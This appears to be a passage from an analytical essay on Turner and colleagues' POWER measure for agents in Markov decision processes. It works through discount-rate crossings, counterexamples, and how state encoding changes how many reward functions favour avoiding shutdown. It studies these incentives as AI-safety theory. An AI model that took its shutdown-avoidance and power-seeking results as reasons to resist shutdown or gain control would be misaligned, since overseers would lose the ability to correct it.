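and otherwise stays where it is. With γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, p is 1/9, so the agent spends nine steps on average in each state before it moves on.

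This value of p makes the extra patience and the slower pace cancel. At rate γ, the first state on the route has weight 1−γ in the average reward per step. In slow motion, the agent is still in that state after k further steps with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so the state's total weight is

(1−γ′) × [1 + γ′(1−p) + γ′²(1−p)² + …] = (1−γ′)/(1 − γ′(1−p))

Substituting p reduces this to 1−γ, the same weight as before. Each later state on the route gets the same fraction of the weight that remains, so the slow-motion agent earns exactly as much per step at γ′ as the original agent earned at γ.

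The optimal policy at γ′ does at least as well as this imitation for every reward function. The same is therefore true on average, so POWER at γ′ is at least as high as at γ. The argument doesn't require uniform rewards, and it still works if some moves have random results, as long as staying always succeeds. It covers any maze where the agent can stand still in every cell.

The imitation fails at upper left because the agent has to leave after one step. If it could stay there, the left-hand pair would match the right-hand pair, and the POWER of lower left would be 2/3 at every discount rate. Being able to stay in every state is enough to keep POWER from falling, but it isn't necessary. In the waiting game, the agent can't stay at wait, yet the POWER of start rises all the way from 2/3 to 3/4.

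## Two choices now or three choices later: where the curves cross

In the waiting game and in the 2021 paper's example, raising the discount rate changed the POWER of some states but never reversed the ranking of any two. A reversal can happen only when one state has better options soon and another has better options later. The early preprint by Turner and colleagues has a small example.

The two states are fork and corridor. From fork, the agent can move to either of two terminal states. From corridor, its only move is to a lobby, where it can move to any of three other terminal states.

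Like wait in the waiting game, fork offers the better of two terminal states, so its POWER is 2/3 at every γ. An agent at corridor first collects the reward of the lobby, which averages 1/2 because the agent can't avoid going there. After that it gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. The next step has weight 1−γ and all later steps together have weight γ, so

POWER(corridor, γ) = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

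This equals 2/3 when γ = 2/3. Below that discount rate fork has more POWER, and above it corridor does.

On a plot, fork is a horizontal line at 2/3 and corridor is a straight line that climbs from 1/2 to 3/4. Fork is 1/6 higher at the left end, and corridor is 1/12 higher at the right end. Compared with fork, corridor gives the agent 1/6 less on the next step and 1/12 more on every step after that, so two later steps make up for the loss on the next one. The lines therefore cross at γ = 2/3, where the later steps together have exactly twice the weight of the next one and the typical horizon is three steps.

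Turner gives the everyday example of two roommates who disagree about which ice cream shop to visit today and where to move next year. They agree that one will pick the shop and the other will pick the home. The first roommate gains short-term power and the second gains long-term power, so which of them gains more power depends on the discount rate.

When an agent must choose between fork and corridor, the power-seeking action is therefore to go to fork if γ < 2/3 and to corridor if γ > 2/3.

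Two results in the blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* help explain why three options don't always give more POWER than two. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, one part of the environment gives more POWER than another if it contains a copy of everything in the other part and something extra. When γ is 1, having more terminal states is enough, even if the paths to them differ. Without the lobby, corridor would contain a copy of fork plus a third option, so it would have more POWER at every γ. The lobby adds a one-step delay, so corridor doesn't contain a copy of fork and only the result for γ = 1 applies. Because POWER is continuous in γ, corridor must also have more POWER when γ is close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, which is 2/3 in this example.

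### Longer delays

Turner and colleagues proved a general rule for forced waits. If the agent has no choice for ℓ steps and then arrives at a state s, the POWER of the state where it began is

(1−γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER(s, γ)

During the wait, the agent passes through ℓ states it did not choose, each with an average reward of 1/2. These steps have weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ and so on, which add up to 1−γ^ℓ. The remaining weight, γ^ℓ, goes to what the agent can achieve from s. Since POWER is never below 1/2, a delay can't increase it.

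The rule also fills a gap in the 2021 paper's example. The only move from upper left is back to lower left, which has POWER 1/2 + 1/(6(1+γ)). The one-step delay multiplies the second term by γ, so upper left has POWER 1/2 + γ/(6(1+γ)). As γ rises from 0 to 1, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 at lower left and rises from 1/2 to 7/12 at upper left, so the two curves meet only at γ = 1.

The rule doesn't apply when the agent chooses to wait. In the waiting game, an agent at start could take the candy instead, so the POWER of start was not a simple mixture of this kind.

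Suppose the agent at corridor needs two steps to reach the lobby instead of one. Corridor's POWER becomes 1/2 + γ²/4, which equals fork's 2/3 when γ² = 2/3, or γ ≈ 0.816. The curve now bends upward, but its endpoints are still 1/2 and 3/4. For a delay of ℓ steps, the curves cross where γ^ℓ = 2/3. At γ = 0.99, corridor has more POWER than fork for delays of up to 40 steps.

Adding more options behind the lobby moves the crossing to the left, but only so far. With n terminal states there, the best one averages n/(n+1), and corridor catches up with fork when

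γ^ℓ = (n+1)/(3(n−1))

For a one-step delay, the right-hand side is 5/9 with four options and 11/27, about 0.41, with ten. It approaches 1/3 as n grows. If an agent's γ is below 1/3, even a million options after one forced step can't match two immediate options, because even a guaranteed reward of 1 from the second step on would not make up for the loss on the first.

The agent also gains POWER by getting through a delay. Moving from the corridor to the lobby, one step away, raises POWER from 1/2 + γ/4 to 3/4, a gain of (1−γ)/4, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, in general, no action increases POWER in expectation at γ = 1. Any long-run average reward the agent could get from the next state is already available from the current one, because the agent can go there first. Staying put, if possible, is therefore always among the most power-seeking actions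 at γ = 1.

### How the reward distribution moves the crossing

The figure of 2/3 depends on uniform rewards. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the expected best of one, two and three draws from some other distribution, still with independent draws from the same distribution for every state. The POWER of fork is m₂, and that of corridor is (1−γ)m₁ + γm₃. They are equal at

γ* = (m₂ − m₁)/(m₃ − m₁)

Dividing every reward by ten, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves γ* unchanged, but changing the shape of the reward distribution can change it.

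A cumulative distribution F(x) gives the chance that a draw falls below x. If F(x) = √x, high rewards are scarce, and half of all draws fall below 1/4. If F(x) = x², high rewards are common, and half of all draws fall above 0.7. The best of n draws falls below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, and a distribution of the form xᵏ has mean k/(k+1). This gives:

| Cumulative distribution | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | Crossing γ* |
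|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (high rewards scarce) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 0.625 |
| x (uniform) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.667 |
| x² (high rewards common) | 2/3 | 4/5 | 6/7 | 0.700 |

At γ = 0.65, corridor has more POWER under the first distribution and fork has more under the other two.

A small trick shows why the crossing moves in this direction. Make three draws and throw one away at random. The better of the two that are left is the highest of the three with probability 2/3. Otherwise the highest was the one thrown away, and the better of the two is the middle draw. So

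m₂ = 2/3 × m₃ + 1/3 × (average of the middle draw)

For any symmetric distribution, the middle of three draws averages m₁. Then m₂ lies two thirds of the way from m₁ to m₃, so the curves cross at γ* = 2/3 whether the distribution is uniform, bell-shaped or a fair coin. When high rewards are scarce, a few large values pull the mean above the middle draw's average. For example, when the CDF is √x, the middle draw averages 0.3 and the mean is 0.333. m₂ is then less than two thirds of the way from m₁ to m₃, so γ* is below 2/3. When high rewards are common, the middle draw averages more than the mean, and γ* is above 2/3.

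Rewards of 0 or 1 allow more extreme cases. If each state has reward 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the expected best of n draws is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. A second draw helps only if the first gave 0, so it adds p(1−p). A third helps only if both of the others gave 0, so it adds p(1−p)². Hence

γ* = p(1−p) / [p(1−p) + p(1−p)²] = 1/(2−p)

For p = 1/2, the curves cross at 2/3 again. For p = 0.01, they cross at about 0.503, because rewards are so rare that two draws almost always fail and a third is nearly as useful as the second. For p = 0.99, they cross at about 0.990, because two draws almost never fail and a third adds almost nothing.

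Turner and colleagues remark in the preprint that agents seek power at lower discount rates when reward is scarce. The crossing point γ* does fall as reward becomes scarcer, but it always stays above 1/2 because a third draw adds less on average than the second did. It has no upper bound below 1. The remark is also about what agents do, and the reward distribution separately affects which action most goals favour.

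The crossing can move further if states don't all share one reward distribution. Many readers will assume the lobby's reward is always 0. In that case, with uniform terminal rewards, the POWER of corridor is 3γ/4, and it overtakes fork only when γ exceeds 8/9.

### Counting a fixed number of steps

Instead of discounting, an agent could also value each of the next T steps equally and ignore everything after them. A commenter on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggested that setting γ to 1 and running the process for fewer turns should be computationally similar to discounting, but doubted that it would work as well for comparing discount rates in one environment.

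For fork and corridor, the comparison is easy to make. With uniform rewards, fork again gives 2/3 per step. An agent at corridor collects an average of 1/2 once and 3/4 on each of the other T−1 steps, so its average per step is

[1/2 + (T−1) × 3/4]/T = 3/4 − 1/(4T)

Corridor's average reward per step is 0.5 for T = 1, 0.625 for T = 2, exactly 2/3 for T = 3 and 0.6875 for T = 4. It ties with fork at three steps, which is also the typical horizon of a discounting agent where the curves cross. Other reward distributions break the tie. At T = 3, corridor is ahead when the cumulative distribution function is √x, and fork is ahead when it is x².

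For longer delays, the two kinds of agent no longer agree. With a forced wait of ℓ steps, the fixed-length agent's average at corridor is 3/4 − ℓ/(4T) for T ≥ ℓ, which equals its average at fork when T = 3ℓ.

| Forced wait | Crossing γ | Typical horizon at that γ | Crossing T without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.667 | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 2 steps | 0.816 | 5.4 steps | 6 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.960 | 25.2 steps | 30 steps |

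The discounting agent needs a shorter horizon because about a third of its weight lies beyond that horizon, where corridor has the advantage, while the fixed-length agent gives those steps no weight. If T is no larger than the delay, corridor's average for the fixed-length agent is exactly 1/2, even with a thousand more options behind the lobby. A discounting agent would give those options some weight, however small.

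A fixed end also makes the best action in a state depend on how many steps remain, so the agent may need one plan for the middle of a run and another for the end. With discounting instead, the future from a given state is the same whenever the agent gets there, so one policy is enough.

Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control from information theory, also needs a fixed number of steps, n. In a deterministic world where the agent can tell all states apart, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. In Fork, that number is two for every n. In Corridor, which has a one-step delay, it is one for n = 1 and three from n = 2 on. Corridor therefore overtakes Fork at two steps, earlier than it does for an agent that adds up reward, because empowerment depends only on where the agent could end up, not on the reward it collects on the way. Turner and colleagues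 object that the choice of n is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate.

In some models the delay has no effect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees in which an agent cares only about the final outcome. If we redraw fork and corridor as trees of that kind and draw each outcome's value independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the best available outcome averages 3/4 in corridor and 2/3 in fork however long the wait, so the curves never cross.

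### Caring about the future and being able to plan for it

So far, "farsighted" has meant a high discount rate, but it can also describe an agent that can plan many steps ahead. Turner pointed out the difference to a reader who had confused the two. In the theorems, even a myopic agent knows every reward and works out its optimal policy. But an agent with limited lookahead may care a lot about rewards it can't yet see.

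An agent with γ close to 1 that sees only the rewards one step away loses nothing at fork, because both terminal states are in view. It also loses nothing at corridor, because it has no choice to make until it reaches the lobby, where it can see all three terminal rewards. It does worse at the crossroads, where it sees only the rewards of fork and corridor themselves. If it goes to whichever is higher, it ends up on each side half of the time, so its long-run average is (2/3 + 3/4)/2, or about 0.71. An agent that could see all five terminal rewards would get the best of five, which averages 0.83.

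A fully informed agent would make the same moves at γ = 0. They are optimal for a myopic agent but mistakes for one that cares about the future.

Turner agreed with the reader that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can't plan far ahead. Suppose that the agent at the crossroads still can't see the terminal rewards but knows how many terminal states lie behind fork and corridor. After moving to a state s, it can expect an average per step of

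(1−γ)R(s) + γ × POWER(s, γ)

At γ = 0.9, corridor's POWER is higher than fork's by about 0.058. Fork's own reward would have to exceed corridor's by 0.525 to outweigh this, which happens for about 11% of reward functions. For the other 89%, the agent should go to corridor. At γ = 0.5, fork has slightly more POWER, and the agent should choose fork more often than corridor. Its bias changes direction at γ = 2/3, where the POWER curves cross.

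With γ close to 1, this agent almost always goes to corridor and averages 0.75. That is better than 0.71 but below 0.83, because for two fifths of reward functions the best of the five terminal rewards is behind fork. An agent that could see all five rewards would go to fork in those cases, even though corridor has more POWER.

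## A state with more POWER that most goals avoid

In the waiting game, the move that led to more POWER was also the one that most reward functions favoured. This is not true in general, though Turner at first claimed it was. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misread one of his results, and in a review he posted a year later under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner wrote that the claim is false. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a counterexample, which also appears in an appendix to the 2021 paper.

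### A detour

Five states are enough for the counterexample. From start, the agent can go north to a state called hill or north-east to fork. As in the previous section, fork leads to two terminal states. At hill, the agent can stay forever or move to fork. No path leads back to start.

When γ = 1, an agent at hill can end up in three places, hill itself or either terminal state, so hill's POWER is 3/4. An agent at fork can end up in only two, so fork's POWER is 2/3. Going north is therefore power-seeking compared with going north-east. But north is optimal only if hill has the highest of the three rewards, which is true for 1/3 of reward functions. For the rest, the best place to end up is beyond fork, and the agent gets there sooner by going north-east. Turner and colleagues give the same three numbers, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/3. The 1/3 doesn't depend on uniform rewards, because under any continuous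 distribution that all states share, each of the three places is equally likely to have the highest reward.

The same conflict exists at every γ above 0. The environment is the waiting game with candy renamed hill, wait renamed fork, and an arrow added from hill to fork. Let H be hill's reward, and let Y be the average reward per step of going straight to fork and then to the better terminal state. An agent that visits hill first and moves to fork later earns a weighted average of H and Y, which can't exceed the larger of the two, so the added arrow changes no reward function's best first move. North is therefore optimal for the same share of reward functions as candy was, (3−γ)/6.

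The arrow does change hill's POWER. Without it, an agent at hill could only get H, and the POWER would be 1/2. With it, the agent gets the larger of H and Y, so the POWER is the average of that larger value, 2/3 + γ²/12, which is the same as at the start of the waiting game.

| γ | POWER of hill | POWER of fork | Share of reward functions for which north is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
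| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.667 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

As the agent becomes more farsighted, hill's lead in POWER grows and fewer goals favour going there.

### Many small losses against a few large ones

If Y is larger than H, going to fork by way of hill lowers the average reward per step by only (1−γ)(Y−H), because the agent spends one step at hill and receives all later rewards one step late. This loss approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The share of one third at γ = 1 is a limit because, at exactly 1, one wasted step doesn't change the long-run average and the two routes to fork would tie.

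At γ = 0.99, north-east is the better move for about 66.5% of reward functions. An agent forced to go north under one of these would lose about 0.004 per step on average. North is better for the other 33.5%, and an agent forced to go north-east would lose about 0.25 per step, since it could never get back to hill. POWER depends on the size of these losses, whereas optimality probability depends only on how often each move is better.

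Someone who must choose the first move before the reward function is drawn should therefore use POWER and go north, which raises the expected reward per step by γ³/12, or about 0.08 at γ = 0.99. In the early preprint, Turner similarly says that an agent "airdropped" into an environment with a random reward function should land in the state with the most POWER if it can choose. But an agent that starts at a fixed state and already knows its goal may do better by going directly to its destination.

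The counterexample depends on the agent caring about the extra time the detour takes. For an agent that cares only about the final outcome, like those in Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, north would be optimal for every goal, because every outcome available at fork is also available from hill. It would tie with north-east for two thirds of goals. Even for such agents, Tarsney proves that no notion of power that most goals favour can rank every pair of options.

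### Where the agent starts

As in the waiting game, POWER and optimality probability are measured from different states. Hill's POWER describes an agent already at hill, while the optimality probability of north describes an agent at start, which may have no reason to go to hill. At γ = 1, the reward functions whose best outcome lies beyond fork contribute 1/2 to hill's POWER of 3/4, so two thirds of that POWER comes from goals for which an agent at start would skip hill.

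Turner gives the example of a traveller who must reach a random point on Earth as quickly as possible. For most destinations, the traveller should start by driving to the nearest airport, unless they have a private jet that can fly anywhere from their home. The airport still offers as many flights as before, so a person there has as much power as before, but the jet owner already has those options without the drive.

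One remedy is to divide the POWER of the agent's starting state among the available moves. At γ = 1, start has POWER 3/4. Reward functions for which north is best contribute 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and those for which north-east is best contribute 1/2. These contributions rank the moves in the same order as the optimality probabilities. Turner and colleagues proved that the two are proportional in the limit γ = 1 if every route that isn't dominated ends in a single state where the agent stays. Otherwise they can disagree, because a contribution is a share of reward functions multiplied by the average reward the agent earns under them.

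### More choices, slightly fewer goals

Another counterexample, from the waiting-game post, has no shared destinations. At a crossroads, the agent can go up to a glade, which is terminal, or right to an oasis. From the oasis it must go to a rock, and from there it can go to either of two terminal states, mountains or a house.

Turner argues that any reasonable notion of power would rank the oasis above the glade, because an agent still has a choice to make at the oasis but not at the glade. POWER ranks them this way at every γ above 0. Yet for some reward distributions and discount rates, more goals favour the glade than the oasis.

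Turner's example draws rewards from a distribution with cumulative distribution function x², so a single draw averages 2/3 and the better of two averages 4/5. The glade has POWER 2/3. At the oasis, the next step is forced and every later step gives the better of two draws, so its POWER is 2/3 + 2γ/15. Turner writes that about 91% of reward functions still favour the glade at γ = 0.12.

This figure doesn't follow from the formula in the post. Let C be the glade's reward and let O, K and M be the rewards of the oasis, the rock and the better terminal state. Going right is worth

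Y = (1−γ)O + γ(1−γ)K + γ²M

per step. The agent should go up if C is larger than Y. Under this distribution, C falls below any number y with probability y², so the glade's share is

1 − (average of Y²)

The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. At γ = 0.12:

- The mean of Y is 2/3 + 2γ²/15, which is 0.6686, and its square is 0.4470.
- A single draw has variance 1/18 and M has variance 2/75. Weighting each by the square of its coefficient in Y gives a variance of 0.0436.

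The average of Y² is therefore 0.4907, and the glade's share is about 51%.

No other discount rate would give 91% either. The mean of Y is never below 2/3 and a variance is never negative, so the average of Y² is at least 4/9 and the glade's share is at most 5/9, or about 56%. Turner repeats the 91% in his review of the post.

The qualitative claim is still correct. The post refers readers to the sixth version of the paper for details, where Turner and colleagues state only that going up is more probably optimal at γ = 0.12 and results in strictly less POWER. Both statements hold, but the majority is 51 to 49. A reader of the post would wrongly think that nearly all goals can favour the state with less POWER in this environment.

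### Why the glade has a slight lead

The glade's lead comes from the shape of the distribution. Half of all draws exceed 0.707, which is above the mean of 2/3, so a single draw exceeds the mean more than half the time. The glade's value is a single draw, while the value of going right is a weighted average of several draws, which tends to stay closer to the mean. If that average always equalled the mean, the glade would have the higher value with probability 5/9.

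A simpler environment isolates this effect. The agent can either enter a terminal state at once or pass through one other state to a different terminal state. It has no further choices after either move, so both lead to states with the same POWER. With uniform rewards, each move is optimal with probability 1/2. When the reward CDF is x², the direct move is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9, which peaks at about 53% when γ = 1/2.

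The early preprint makes the same comparison but reverses its direction. Turner gives the longer route a share of (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is above one half, but this is the direct move's share under the cumulative distribution x³. The later post has the direction right.

In the glade example, the choice at the rock works against the glade. Multiplying out the average of Y² gives the glade's share as

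1/2 + γ/9 − 13γ²/45 + γ³/9 − γ⁴/10

The first γ term is the advantage of a single draw over an average. The choice between the mountains and the house matters only from the third step on, where its weight is γ², which is too small at low γ to offset that advantage. The glade's share peaks at 51.1% near γ = 0.21 and drops below 50% at about γ = 0.43.

With uniform rewards, as in the waiting game, only the mean of Y matters, so spreading the reward over several draws gives the glade no advantage. The glade's share is 1/2 − γ²/6.

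| γ | Glade's share, distribution x² | Glade's share, uniform | Oasis's lead in POWER, distribution x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.016 |
| 0.21 | 0.511 | 0.493 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.458 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

At γ = 0.12, the same graph favours the glade under one distribution and the oasis under the other. Turner and colleagues conclude that the graph alone cannot determine when the power-seeking action is also more likely to be optimal.

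Some conditions still provably guarantee that one action is both power-seeking and optimal more often than another. In the post's simplified version, the first action must lead to more terminal states than the second, the two sets of terminal states must not overlap, and γ must be close enough to 1. The detour example breaks the no-overlap condition because north and north-east both lead to fork's two terminal states. The glade example has no overlap, but its γ of 0.12 is too low.

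### What to plot

A plot of POWER against γ for the detour example would show hill's curve above fork's at every γ between 0 and 1, even though under most goals the agent would go to fork rather than hill at all of these values. A heat map of POWER also doesn't show which cells an agent from elsewhere would visit.

To support the claim that agents "tend to seek power", a plot should specify a starting state and show the optimality probability of each action available there, using the same reward distribution and discount rates γ as the POWER curves. The claim then holds at the values of γ where the action leading to more POWER also has the higher optimality probability.

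An action can be optimal for more goals than any other action without being optimal for most goals, so the comparison has to be with the other actions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going right is optimal for 2/5 of reward functions at γ = 1. That is a larger share than any other action has, but going right is still suboptimal for the other 3/5.

The size of the lead matters as well. The glade's 50.9% and the 91% in the post would both count as "more probably optimal", but only the larger figure would let anyone predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. A lead this small is also easy to miss when a program estimates the shares by sampling. To distinguish 50.9% from an even split by two standard errors, the program would need more than 11,000 random reward functions.

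## One shutdown state or many: how the model fixes the answer

Turner used an eleven-cell grid, adapted from a standard AI textbook, to ask how many goals favour shutdown. The agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, but it can never leave the cell that represents shutdown. In the textbook, the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal cell, and the optimal policy avoids the inescapable cell. Some other reward functions would make the inescapable cell the best place to be, and drawing rewards at random gives the share that do.

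As γ approaches 1, only the cell where the agent ends up matters. An active agent can reach all eleven cells, so shutdown is optimal only if it has the highest of the eleven rewards, which happens for 1/11 of reward functions, or about 9%. In the same limit, shutdown has POWER 1/2 and every other cell has POWER 11/12.

Each of the other ten cells is also the best place to end up for 1/11 of reward functions. Shutdown differs because the agent can't pass through it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room. Few goals would make it stay at the centre forever, but it may often cross the centre on its way somewhere else. An agent that does best to end up anywhere other than shutdown must never enter it.

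### An agent next to the shutdown cell

At γ = 0, the size of the grid doesn't affect how often shutdown is optimal. If an agent next to shutdown has n possible next states, including shutdown and its current state, then entering shutdown is optimal with probability 1/n. With three next states, it is optimal for a third of reward functions, even if the grid has a million cells further away.

For an agent in this position, 1/11 is the lowest possible share at any γ, because nothing beats entering shutdown at once when it has the highest reward. An upper limit is also easy to find. Let C be the reward of shutdown and M the highest reward among the other ten cells, and suppose the agent can reach each of those cells within five moves. It can then collect M from the fifth step onwards, which is worth at least γ⁴M per step. Shutdown can be optimal only if C is at least that large. Since M averages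 10/11, the probability of this is

1 − γ⁴ × 10/11

At γ = 0.99, the share is therefore between 9.1% and 12.7%. At γ = 0.9, the upper limit is 40%, which says little.

### Counting end states

The tic-tac-toe position from the waiting-game post works the same way. Turner built a fixed opponent into the environment, so each move by the agent triggers an automatic reply. The one move that prolongs the game leads to five of the ten final boards, so a farsighted agent makes that move for half of reward functions.

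In general, suppose the agent can reach N end states where it can stay forever, and one move is the only way to reach n of them. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that this move is optimal approaches n/N as γ approaches 1.

The number of shutdown states depends on which outcomes the model treats as separate states. In the tic-tac-toe example, the five moves that end the game all lose it. If the model recorded only whether the agent won, drew or lost, those five moves would lead to the same end state. Suppose the agent could still win or draw by playing on. Losing would then have the highest of the three rewards for a third of reward functions, so a farsighted agent would lose at once for at most a third of them, instead of half.

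### Splitting the shutdown state

We can do the opposite to the grid and divide shutdown into k distinguishable states. Perhaps the agent is a robot, and the model records the position of its arm when the power goes off. If the robot can choose that position, there are k + 10 end states, and some version of shutdown has the highest reward with probability

k/(k+10)

If the robot can't control the arm and all k positions are equally likely, entering shutdown is worth the average of k rewards. That average tends to be close to 1/2, so it rarely exceeds the highest reward among ten other cells.

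| Versions of shutdown, k | Shutdown's share if the agent chooses the version | Shutdown's share if chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 90 | 90% | 0.1% |

As k grows, the middle column approaches 100%. The last column approaches 1/1,024, the probability that all ten other rewards are below 1/2. So extra versions of shutdown make it more attractive only if the agent can choose between them.

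Every version of shutdown is terminal, so its POWER is 1/2 for any k. If an active agent can choose the version, the agent's POWER at γ = 1 is (k+10)/(k+11). This rises from 11/12 to 100/101 as k goes from 1 to 90, only because the agent has more ways to be shut down. Avoiding shutdown is therefore power-seeking for every k, and its lead in POWER grows even as the share of goals that favour it falls from 91% to 10%.

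Extra detail leaves the share unchanged if it divides every end state equally. If the model also recorded the colour of a light that the agent could set to red or green before settling in an end state, there would be 22 end states, two of them shutdown, and the share would still be 1/11.

### Pac-Man and the choice of encoding

Critics of the power-seeking results raised this problem early on, and Turner answered with the example of Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends. A critic could ask why this counts as one end state rather than five googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Turner agrees that if reward functions could assign different rewards to that many ways of being caught, most reward functions would make it optimal to die immediately.

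He denies that anyone can simply assume so many states, because whoever builds an agent decides what it observes and what actions it can output. If the agent observes the game screen, its states are the screens the game can display, and anyone can count the ones that show a caught player. Someone who proposes a different MDP must therefore either dispute how the game works or predict that the builders will give the agent a different encoding.

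Turner and colleagues use a Pac-Man position in which going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Their "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so later deaths count as separate outcomes that a surviving player can still reach. The count of outcomes therefore supports the claim that most goals favour not dying now, but not the claim that most goals favour never dying.

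One commenter objected that Turner had only moved the subjective decision to the choice of encoding. They proposed a Pac-Man model in which the only states are the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. With one end state on each side, both moves lead to the same POWER, and each is optimal for half of all reward functions. The commenter didn't think this was a good model, because an agent that saw so little would play badly, but thought a model with five googolplex game-over states would be needlessly complicated. They expected most reasonable models between these extremes to give the same answer about which actions seek power.

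Turner replied that a task doesn't need a unique encoding. To predict what an agent will do, we need beliefs about which encoding its builders will use, and the theorems then apply to each possible encoding. This answers the charge of subjectivity well, but it also implies that a figure like 1/11 applies only to one design, so two teams building agents for the same task could get different shares.

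### A state that records every action

Ofer, another commenter, made a stronger objection that doesn't involve adding versions of shutdown by hand. Suppose a sales chatbot's state is the full text of the conversation so far. Two different sequences of messages never lead to the same state, so the graph is a tree. If the chatbot always has the same number of possible messages, every state has the same number of branches. If the customer's replies also depend only on what the chatbot has written, all the branches from a given state have the same shape, so with independent rewards they lead to equal POWER. This holds even for a message that makes the customer close the window, as long as the state keeps recording what the chatbot writes afterwards.

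A two-step example is enough to show the effect. An agent has two buttons, A and B. At the first step, pressing A disconnects the buttons from a lamp, and pressing B leaves them connected. If the buttons are still connected at the second step, pressing A turns the lamp red and pressing B turns it green, and the lamp keeps that colour. If they are disconnected, the lamp stays dark whatever the agent presses.

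If the state records only the lamp and whether it is connected, the model is the same as the waiting game, with "disconnected" in place of candy. Pressing A leads to POWER 1/2 and pressing B to POWER 2/3. As γ rises, the share of reward functions for which pressing A is optimal falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

If the state also records both presses, the agent can go on to AA or AB after A, and to BA or BB after B. The lamp is dark in both AA and AB, but they are different states with separately drawn rewards. The agent can therefore choose the better of two draws after either first press, so both first moves lead to POWER 2/3. Each is optimal for half of reward functions at every γ. Disconnecting the lamp no longer reduces the agent's POWER, even though the lamp works exactly as before.

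Turner answered that the change comes from the rewards as well as the graph. We can keep the record of presses but let the reward depend only on the lamp and its connection. AA and AB then always have the same reward, and the original results return:

| What the state records | What the reward depends on | POWER after A | POWER after B | Share for A, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and connection | Lamp and connection | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
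| Lamp, connection and presses | Everything in the state | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lamp, connection and presses | Lamp and connection | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

### When the tree argument fails

The tree must keep branching whatever the agent does. If disconnecting the buttons also stopped the recording, the agent would have only one possible future after A, and the POWER of that state would fall back to 1/2. Ofer agreed that POWER generally correlates with keeping influence in environments where the agent can lose it, because the graph of such an environment is never a tree with constant branching.

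Ofer and Turner disagreed about which kind of environment resembles the real world. Ofer imagined a state that lists the position of every atom. If the physics is deterministic and reversible, the present state is enough to work out the whole past, including every action, unless two actions had exactly the same effect. A security camera whose footage is part of the state could also preserve a record of past actions. Turner replied that the camera can't record the choices of a robot that no longer exists, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply. Ofer's log, by contrast, would have to keep recording the robot's choices even after its destruction.

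Ofer then considered a robot that is locked in a small box instead of destroyed. It can't affect anything outside, but it can still rearrange what is in the box. For anyone who cares about the outside world, being locked in is almost as bad as being destroyed. But if every arrangement of atoms has a separate reward, the robot may have as many distinguishable futures in the box as it had outside.

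Turner and Ofer both accepted that POWER is equal across the branches of such a tree when rewards are independent. Turner concluded that most goals favour no particular action there, unless we restrict which goals count. Ofer found this implausible, because adding a log that affects nothing else shouldn't remove an agent's reasons for gaining control. Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by how likely an AI is to have it, which would favour simple ones. Turner agreed that we can calculate POWER with such weights but wasn't sure they would have the effect Ofer wanted, since it is easy to write a reward function that gives 1 if the log begins with a certain sequence of actions and 0 otherwise. Ofer answered that only a tiny fraction of the reward functions that depend on the log are that simple.

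The same lamp shows how much depends on what goals are about. Suppose the agent presses a button ten more times after the first step, and a connected lamp takes the colour of the latest press. Instead of adding up rewards, draw one value at random for each outcome that the goal distinguishes:

| What the goal distinguishes | Outcomes after disconnecting | Outcomes after staying connected | Share of goals that favour disconnecting |
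|---|---|---|---|
| The final colour | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,025 |
| The sequence of presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same pattern in a similar example with pixels. The tendency to keep control was moderate for goals about states, much stronger for goals about whole histories of observations, and absent for goals about histories that include the agent's actions. Turner wrote that optimal behaviour in the last case would tend to look like random twitching.

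### Shuffling rewards instead of drawing them

The early theorems assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues removed that assumption by considering permutations of a reward function, which keep the same list of rewards but change which state gets which reward.

There are six ways to assign the rewards 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to the waiting game's three terminal states. When γ is near 1, taking the candy is optimal in the two assignments that give candy the 0.9, and waiting is optimal in the other four.

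The proof swaps the rewards of candy and chocolate in every assignment that makes candy the best place to end up. Chocolate is then the best, so the agent should wait. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour waiting as favour candy, whatever the rewards are and wherever they came from.

The formal definition of "most" covers reward distributions as well as single reward functions. One option has more POWER than another for most distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its permutations give the first option more POWER as give the second more. Ties count for neither option. The same definition applies to optimality probability.

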